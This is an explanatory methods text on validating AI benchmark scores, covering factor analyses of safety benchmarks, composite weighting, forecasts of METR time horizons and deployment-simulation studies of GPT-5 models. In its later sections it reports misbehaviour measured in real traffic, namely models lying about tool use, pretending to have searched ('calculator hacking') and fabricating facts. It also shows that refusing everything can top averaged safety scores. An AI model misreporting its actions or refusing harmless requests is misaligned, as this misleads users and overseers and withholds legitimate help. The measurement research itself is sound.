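Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed eight safety benchmarks in the largest study of how such benchmarks relate to one another. They estimated a score for each of 134 models on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on those scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They chose three, but acknowledged that the choice between two and three isn't clear from the data.

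The strongest relationships fit what Desai and colleagues found. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, correlated 0.89, so running both adds little information. Each correlated about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. In this analysis, OR-Bench-Hard is at the opposite end of the same factor as the refusal benchmarks. Both kinds of test may therefore largely reflect how strict a model is, with strictness helping it on the refusal benchmarks and hurting it on OR-Bench-Hard.

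The names of the other two factors are less secure. The table lists each factor's benchmarks and how the team marked the answers.

| Factor, as the team named it | Benchmarks | What marked the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model for TruthfulQA and a classifier for Do-Not-Answer |
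| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program that looks for set phrases |

The factors match the grading methods as well as they match the concepts. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so by content it would belong with HarmBench. But it shares a grading method with Health-ORSC, a test of health questions, because a program marks both by searching for set phrases. A model that refuses in unusual words would lose marks on both, however safe it is. Similarly, Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests and looks out of place in a truthfulness factor.

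The factors may not be only method effects. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65 even though their graders differ, and the conflict between refusal and over-refusal would make sense under any grader. But the design can't separate the effect of the concept being measured from the effect of the grader. Regrading all the refusal benchmarks with one common method would be an easy way to test whether AdvBench still differs from the others.

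Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their labels summaries of the pattern, not necessarily validated constructs. Such results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks and found two dimensions, one of them reasoning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found no reasoning dimension, but they had not included any reasoning benchmarks.

### When an average safety score is defensible

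An average always involves weights, even if nobody chose them. Five of the eight benchmarks in that study reward refusing harmful requests, and one rewards answering harmless ones. The table gives results for three invented models on those six benchmarks, assuming that each model scores the same on all five refusal benchmarks.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average over six benchmarks | Average over two behaviours |
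|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 50% | 87.5 | 72.5 |
| Balanced | 80% | 85% | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 83.3 | 50.0 |

In the average over six benchmarks, a model that refuses everything ranks above the balanced model. The average over two behaviours puts the balanced model first, but weighting the two equally also needs justification. Before adding a benchmark to such an average, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest checking whether it measures something the others don't and whether it is scored in the same direction.

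An average of safety benchmarks is easiest to defend when they all measure the same thing. Evidence for this would be that their scores correlate more with each other, across formats and graders, than with capability, and that extra dimensions don't improve predictions on benchmarks left out of the fit. A set of similar refusal benchmarks might pass this test, but a mixture of refusal, bias and truthfulness benchmarks probably wouldn't.

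An average is also easier to defend when its purpose is modest. Ai2's model predicted individual hidden answers more accurately than benchmark averages did (79% against 70%). But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models by how they would do on further items from the same benchmark. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety well enough for some purposes. It can't show that one model is safer than another in any particular respect.

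The remaining case is a deliberate composite like the Apgar score. Its parts don't have to agree, but it needs weights that suit a stated decision. Few safety benchmarks provide such weights. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity levels.

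Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often real users make such requests. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column follows from the first two. The paper's printed results for violence and sexual content are different and don't match its own inputs.

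| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The refusal rates are fairly close, but the expected failures differ by a factor of about 800. The failure estimates are rough because the benchmark's requests may be harder or easier to refuse than real ones. An average weighted by frequency would mostly reflect how the model handles sexual content. Someone who thinks a failure on self-harm is more than about 800 times as serious as one on sexual content would still put self-harm first.

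Anyone who publishes a composite score should also publish the weights, the reasons for them and each separate score. If one kind of failure would be unacceptable no matter how well the model does elsewhere, setting a minimum for the score that measures it is safer than relying on any average.

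## Predict the results of later models and other tests

Publishing a forecast before a model is tested is the strongest commonly used test of a capability score, because nobody can adjust the score to fit results that don't yet exist. Checks of what a score is made of usually rely on existing results, and even when those results are carefully split, researchers can make choices that happen to fit them.

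### How to run a forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the word-problem score predicts how next year's models will do at scheduling.

1. Freeze the score. Save the items, the marking rule, the fitted parameters and the zero and unit of the scale, so that a new model can get a score without a new fit.
2. Freeze the formula that turns the score into a prediction, and do the same for each rival, such as release date.
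3. Publish the formulas with intervals. State which version of a model counts, at which settings, and what happens if its result is beyond what the test can measure.
4. When a model appears, calculate its score, make the prediction and report how far off it was, whether or not it succeeded.

Freezing the score is harder when someone else calculates it. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, based partly on internal benchmarks. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the company scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used before, and the scores of earlier models shifted slightly. A formula based on the old scores no longer applied, so the post uses a new one.

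An interval that covers every plausible result can't fail, so the scoring rule should reward narrow intervals as well as correct ones. One standard rule is the interval score, where lower is better:

width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the result falls outside it

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each percentage point by which the result falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score. If the researcher predicts 50% to 70% and the model gets 71%, the interval score is 60, with 20 from the interval's width and 40 from the miss. An interval from 30% to 90% would have contained the result but also scored 60, because it is 60 points wide. One forecast is weak evidence. Well-calibrated 95% intervals should contain about 19 results in 20, and checking that takes many models that are not closely related.

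A forecast that starts from the new model's own score tests that score, while one that starts from a date, like Ho and colleagues' extension of the capability trend, also depends on the pace of AI development.

### Formulas fixed in May 2024

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) forecast models' performance on harder tasks from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. They reduced the benchmark scores of 77 models to three principal components, which together accounted for about 97% of the variation, and fitted S-shaped curves that predict performance on the harder tasks from these components. They fitted most of the curves using only the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and kept the 30 trained with more compute for testing.

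In May 2024 they published the fitted formulas and promised to report four months later how well these predicted new models. One formula predicts accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, when a model writes out its reasoning:

log-odds of success = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

Each benchmark's name stands for the model's accuracy on it, from 0 to 1. For Llama-2-70B, one of the larger models left out of the fit, the formula gives log-odds of 0.42, or an accuracy of about 60%. The negative weight on XWinograd, a multilingual test, makes little sense as a description of what mathematics requires. Weights on closely correlated benchmarks are often unstable in this way, but the formula can still predict well.

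By 1 September the team had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the formulas. The forecasts for GSM8K were reasonable and more accurate than predictions from training compute. The forecasts for answers without written reasoning followed the general trend but were, in the team's words, "a bit off". The formulas also extrapolated well on tasks such as unscrambling words, which other researchers had called "emergent" because models seem to become able to do them suddenly.

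This is good evidence that scores from ordinary benchmarks carry over to later models. It would be stronger with a pass mark, because the published table of formulas contains no intervals and "reasonable" is a judgement made from the graphs. Many of the new models were also successors to models in the original collection, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Training compute is a weak baseline across families because they differ in how efficiently they use it. A plain average of the benchmarks would have been harder to beat. Three components gave the most reliable predictions, so the result supports using a small set of scores rather than a single index.

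Ruan and colleagues also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. GPT-4's results already existed, and GPT-4 was the only model in the test set for one of the two agent benchmarks. On the other benchmark, the predictions were somewhat too low when the team held out a larger share of the models.

### Forecasts that start from a date

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how the best agents would do a year later. Working with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, they extended the trend in the leading models' Elo ratings, which come from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the expected rating into a benchmark score.

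They first tried several methods on past data from 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and predicting the results of newer ones.

| Predictor | Root mean squared error, in points |
|---|---|
| First principal component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

These errors apply when the forecaster knows the newer model's value on the predictor. They are useful evidence of incremental validity because a general index built without the target benchmark had less than half the error of release date. The team based its published forecasts on Elo ratings because they were available for almost every leading model.

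| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast for January 2026, best setup | Date of reaching the target | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

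The target for the first two benchmarks is 90% with the best setup. For RE-Bench, it is a score of 1, the level of human experts.

The SWE-bench forecast did well. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists scores that developers reported for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score from before the end of January 2026, 80.9%, which was about six points below the forecast for the best setup. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April, scored 93.9%, passing 90% about a month later than the central forecast. Someone other than the developers may have scored above 80.9% by January with a different setup, which would make the error smaller. The developers' scores don't test the 54% forecast, which was for a scaffold with three basic tools and a limit of 50 messages.

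Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that reason at length before answering. The January figure was, if anything, too high. But the interval for reaching 90% was almost two years wide, so it was an easy test to pass. RE-Bench's interval of nearly eight years would be even easier.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind is only indirect evidence about the rating. If ratings rose faster than expected but each point raised SWE-bench scores less than expected, the two errors could cancel. The researcher can separate them by putting the new model's actual rating into the old curve. This works only if old and new ratings are comparable, which they may not be, because an Elo rating depends on which other models are in the pool.

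Experts' forecasts can also miss because progress speeds up. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher who now works at METR wrote that software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 already felt "much too conservative" the following month.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Several forecasters have tested capability indices by using them to predict METR's time horizons, an influential measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

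METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). People with relevant expertise attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as those in IRT, but a task's difficulty comes from human times and not from the models' results. The scale therefore has a real unit, and adding new models doesn't move the old ones. That makes the time horizon a more independent criterion than another benchmark index would be.

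Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The two lengths are 3.4 doublings apart, which implies a β of about 0.41. The curve predicts a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects two common misreadings. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with that horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every 12-hour task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

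Time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), based on a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days. *METR Time Horizons* estimates faster growth since 2024, at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

### Objections to the time horizon

Some critics think developers could game the measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range and their topics were public. A developer could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR keeps tasks private, requires the companies that host open models for it to retain no data, and has people review runs that look like cheating. These precautions protect the solutions but don't stop developers from training models on the same topics. One reply to the post was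 that the evidence for exponential growth also includes six years of earlier results and similar trends in other datasets. That evidence supports the trend well, but it gives much less support to a single model's estimate, which is what a validation study has to defend.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are unlike most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR accepts this, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by an algorithm. A January note for METR (2026), by one of the method's main developers, suggests that the gap will last because developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can mark, so any automatically marked test will tend to overstate their abilities. Horizons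 also vary by field, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

Task length may also partly measure specialist skill. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argued that only very good programmers can finish tasks longer than about eight hours, and that a 16-hour task is really two 8-hour tasks joined together. METR's rules address the second point by requiring each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour work.

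The point about skill is harder to answer. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. According to the January note, including those attempts would make tasks look longer. If only the strongest programmers finish a task, their times may make it look shorter than it would be for a typical professional. A model might also fail because it lacks some rare knowledge rather than because the task is long. Comparing models' results on equally long tasks, some needing common knowledge and others rare knowledge, would show how much this matters.

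The choice of curve also matters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the fitting procedure cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Most other reasonable versions of the statistical model would lower these horizons further and often raise the 80% horizons. This may be because a single curve can't easily fit both a model's near-perfect record on short tasks and its results on long ones. For example, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours long, but the curve above predicts about 86% in the middle of that range.

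### An 87-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published a chart of its internal capability index showing the model well above the previous trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, converted the jump into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours.

METR tested an early version of the model in March but didn't publish the result until 8 May. The post discusses Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, and METR's result appears only in a later update below the post. The estimate was therefore almost certainly public before the result, though not before the test. It still counts as a forecast, provided that the forecaster didn't know the result.

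The conversion has four steps:

1. Anthropic estimated that if the faster trend began after Opus 4.6, its index was now rising 4.28 times as fast as before.
2. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months. If they sped up by the same factor, they would double every 0.7 months.
3. Two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, which allows 2 ÷ 0.7 = 2.86 doublings.
4. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and 12 × 2^2.86 is about 87.

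The problems start at the first step, where the faster trend of 67.4 points a year amounts to about 11 points in two months, but the jump was only 8 points by the post's own reading of the chart. Other readings of the same evidence give much lower estimates. The table still uses the three-month doubling time and the 12-hour starting point.

| How to measure the jump | Doublings | Estimated 50% horizon |
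|---|---|---|
| Index rising 4.28 times as fast for two months | 2.86 | 87 hours |
| 8 points, at the old rate of 15.7 a year | 2.04 | 49 hours |
| 7 points, read from a later version of the chart | 1.78 | 41 hours |
| Index rising 1.86 times as fast, if the change began at Opus 4.5 | 1.24 | 28 hours |

The 1.86 in the last row is also Anthropic's estimate. METR's result for the early version was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour estimate is above that interval and the other three are inside it. The result is evidence against the conversion that gave 87 hours, but it isn't enough to determine whether the index overstated the jump.

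One possible reason is that METR and Anthropic measured different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early checkpoint from a much stronger one in April. If METR tested the early checkpoint and the index score is for the later one, we would expect METR's result to be lower.

METR also had too few long tasks to measure long horizons reliably. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Suppose two models have horizons of 16 and 87 hours, and their success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6. They would have a 40% and a 64% chance of completing a 32-hour task. With five such tasks, each model's measured success rate would have a standard error of about 22 points, almost as large as the 24-point gap between them. Shorter tasks add some information,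 but only if the fitted curve correctly describes how success falls with task length.

The starting point was also uncertain, with a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of about 5 to 66 hours. Multiplying both ends by the same 2^2.86 gives a range of 39 to 478 hours, which overlaps METR's interval for Mythos Preview. The post gave no interval for its estimate, so there was no agreed threshold for judging it wrong.

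The 80% horizon is a better check because METR has many more tasks of the relevant length. It rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes for the early Mythos Preview, which is 1.4 doublings (the update beneath the post gives 1.6). This is much closer to the lower rows of the table than to 2.86. However, the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent results.

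Donahue made a more direct forecast by fitting a line between the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index built in the same way as the ECI from developer-reported scores. Fitted to 14 models released since late 2024, the line predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours. The 80% figure was close to METR's 3.1 hours. The apparent match at 16 hours is weaker evidence because METR reported that number as a minimum, and because six different curves fitted to a longer list of models gave values from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The page is dated 7 April but mentions a release on 8 April, so its author must have edited it after 7 April. A copy lodged with a third party would have confirmed when the forecast was made.

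Predictions from single benchmarks were even less dependable. A commenter in a discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* used a conversion from SWE-bench Verified scores that implied a 5.7-fold increase in time horizon, but distrusted it because nobody knew at what score the benchmark would saturate. Donahue fitted a different curve to the same benchmark and got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, slightly less than METR's estimate for Opus 4.6.

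All of these conversions assume that equal gaps on an index represent equal numbers of doublings. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, August 2026) argues that benchmark data may only rank models and not show how much better one is than another. Donahue's line fitted past models with an R² of 0.977, which suggests the spacing was fairly regular up to Opus 4.6. But a forecast for a new leading model has to extrapolate beyond the range of the data, where the spacing may not stay regular.

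The most successful forecast in this episode was about METR's tasks. On 12 April, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* predicted that METR would be unable to show that Mythos Preview was significantly better than Opus 4.6. METR's interval for the early version of Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, does lie entirely within its interval for Opus 4.6. A METR researcher replied to the post, agreeing that the shortage of long tasks was a problem but saying that comparisons between models are more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because much of the uncertainty comes from tasks that all the models share. METR was trying to add longer tasks, but one new set, made with Epoch AI, was partly saturated before it was finished.

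### Benchmark scores and real work

Predicting METR's results still means predicting one test from others. There is less evidence connecting scores to paid work, and it is more mixed. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance software jobs, each with the price the client paid. According to METR's January note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and the note's author still doesn't know why. Models would be expected to fail more often on expensive jobs, since price should roughly indicate how long a job takes. Either price is a poor guide to length in this set of jobs, or length is a poor guide to difficulty.

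Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview show that test scores and judgements about work can differ widely. Three of Anthropic's internal research tasks have a threshold that it equates to 40 hours of expert work, and the model passed two of them. But only one of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. In a separate poll, 130 staff members estimated how much the model increased their productivity, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this increase would less than double the overall pace of research, which also depends on computing power.

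These figures are weak evidence about validity. The poll was informal and voluntary, the respondents work for the company that built the model, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. More importantly, both surveys concern one model. Testing whether scores predict useful work requires several models with different scores doing the same work.

To test the word-problem score, a company could give twenty models the same real rostering jobs and have managers rate the rosters without knowing which model made them. It could then check whether the score predicts the ratings better than release date does. It should also record how long staff spend writing instructions, checking the output and fixing mistakes. The METR note lists similar measurements as necessary to convert a time horizon into a gain in research speed. A model that needs half as many corrections may not save twice as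 much time, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to fix.

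## Test a risk score against behaviour in use

A risk score is harder to test than a capability score, which a company can test by giving twenty models the same rostering jobs and rating the results. Serious failures are rare, so most trials contain none, and people outside the developer hear about only some of those that occur. Developers also usually respond to a high risk score by adding safeguards or delaying the release, which changes the outcome the score was meant to predict.

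### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 safety tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)^1,000

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. That rate would produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 tests raises the limit from about 0.3% to 0.47%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the limit after 1,000 tests with no recorded failures is 0.6%.

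The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 on these prompts and in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The model produced harassment on 21.0% of the relevant prompts but in 0.063% of real replies, a ratio of about 330. For sexual content the figures were 6.7% and 0.11%, a ratio of about 60. Harassment was therefore more common than sexual content in the test but less common in real use.

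Testing each request only once can also miss failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with published weights on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, with its most likely reply, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference between the models that the single-reply test missed.

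Some of those harmful answers may be grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests had a flagged reply, so the grader must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of Olmo's harmless replies.

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of replies needed by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common. They then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by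 several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk when another user words the request differently.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between queries. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the method forecasts how high these will go:

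1. Draw a sample of m queries, such as 1,000, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of queries that score at least as high, which is 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the result back to a probability.

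The last step gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Only one query in n has a probability above Q(n). (The paper prints −b in the first formula, which doesn't follow from its own line.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern.

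In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the last two are forecasts. For simplicity, the line goes through two points instead of ten.

| Share of queries | −log p | ψ | Elicitation probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
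| 1 in 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

No query in the test had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to cause a failure about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the probability in the first row were 1 in 100,000, the probability in the last row would be about 1 in 360.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into separate sets, fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the results for 10,000 or more others. In the main tests, they used two Claude models and their base versions, and measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because calculating it takes little compute. The rival method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the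 highest ten.

| What they forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per query | 19-fold | 330-fold |

These factors are converted from average errors in base-10 logarithms. For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 47-fold average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

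A smaller test counted any reply containing a key piece of dangerous information, which is closer to what a developer cares about. The typical error was 1.5-fold, compared with about 3-fold for assuming that nothing would exceed the highest probability in the test. These probabilities were larger, which left less room for order-of-magnitude errors.

The method is therefore useful for warning that a model may fail in use even if it showed no failures in testing, but it is much less reliable for estimating how often the model will fail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and their new queries came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real attackers change their queries in response to the model. A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), assumes the forecasting method works and fine-tunes models so that their worst failures are easier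 to forecast from a small set of tasks.

### Forecasts compared with traffic after release

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour for several GPT-5 models. They call their method deployment simulation:

1. Sample past ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
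3. Use AI graders to label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same graders on a sample of the new model's real replies.

Unlike lists of incidents, the sample of real traffic also counts the uses that went well. For GPT-5.4, it contained about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

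| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error of its forecast rates at 1.5-fold. Across three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some behaviours are always common and others always rare, so a forecaster could do well on both measures by assuming that the rates don't change. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold for both the simulation and that assumption.

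The registered test gave the same result. The simulation did better than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. That comparison favours the simulation, because it selects the cases in which assuming no change had to fail, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be. Still, a forecast that catches large changes, such as the jump in lying about tools, is valuable even if it adds noise elsewhere.

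All five errors that exceeded a factor of two, including the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, were underestimates, which is the dangerous direction. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, which removes any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The team estimates that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

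The same graders marked the forecasts and the outcomes, so the study tests whether one set of grader labels predicts another. If a grader wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000, the error adds 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and observed rates, making them look more alike. A human check of a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies would show how much of the agreement comes from shared grading errors.

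The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The study also tested something closer to an ordinary safety score. For each category, the team fitted a line between earlier models' failure rates on Challenging Prompts and their failure rates in use:

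log(rate in use) = α log(rate on the test) + β

Each line was fitted to only three points, one for each earlier model. The simulation did better than the lines in six of nine categories for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected a mistake in the lines after seeing the outcomes, and doesn't count this as a confirmed prediction.

A simpler check is whether a change in the test score predicts the direction of the change in use. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by at least half. Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction in seven, the wrong direction in three, and no change in three. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12. The three cases with no predicted change all concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism test prompts, so the test could not register the rise in extremist content in real use between GPT-5 and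 GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies.

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often misaligned behaviours occur in real use. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours tied to tools and long tasks, which the old conversations seldom involve. Replaying public conversations can therefore give a rough idea of ordinary chat failures, but not of how an agent will behave.

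Later forecasts have been harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published at release in April, estimated that 56 per 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that the simulation had changed too much to compare the April forecasts fairly with real rates. It forecast 8.6 harassment cases per 100,000 replies for the new model and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in that category. Most of the drop therefore probably reflects the new measuring procedure. A developer that adopts a better procedure can still check its earlier forecasts by running the old one once more on the new traffic.

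### Incidents as a criterion

Most outsiders have only disclosed incidents to go on. The number they see is roughly

uses × failure rate × chance that someone notices × chance that someone discloses it

A risk score is supposed to predict the second term, but the other three can vary more between models. Suppose model A has 12 known incidents in 1.2 billion uses and model B has 3 in 100 million. A has four times as many known incidents, but B has three times as many per use. If B's developer also discloses half the share of failures that A's does, B's true rate is six times A's. Developers rarely publish any of these figures, so a ranking of models by incidents may mostly reflect their popularity and their developers' openness.

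Incident reports can refute a claim of low risk more easily than they can support one. If a developer claims fewer than one serious failure per 100 million uses, a billion uses should produce fewer than ten. Forty confirmed failures would contradict the claim, and any unreported ones would make the actual rate even higher. But the claim would not be confirmed if only five were known, because another fifty might have gone unreported.

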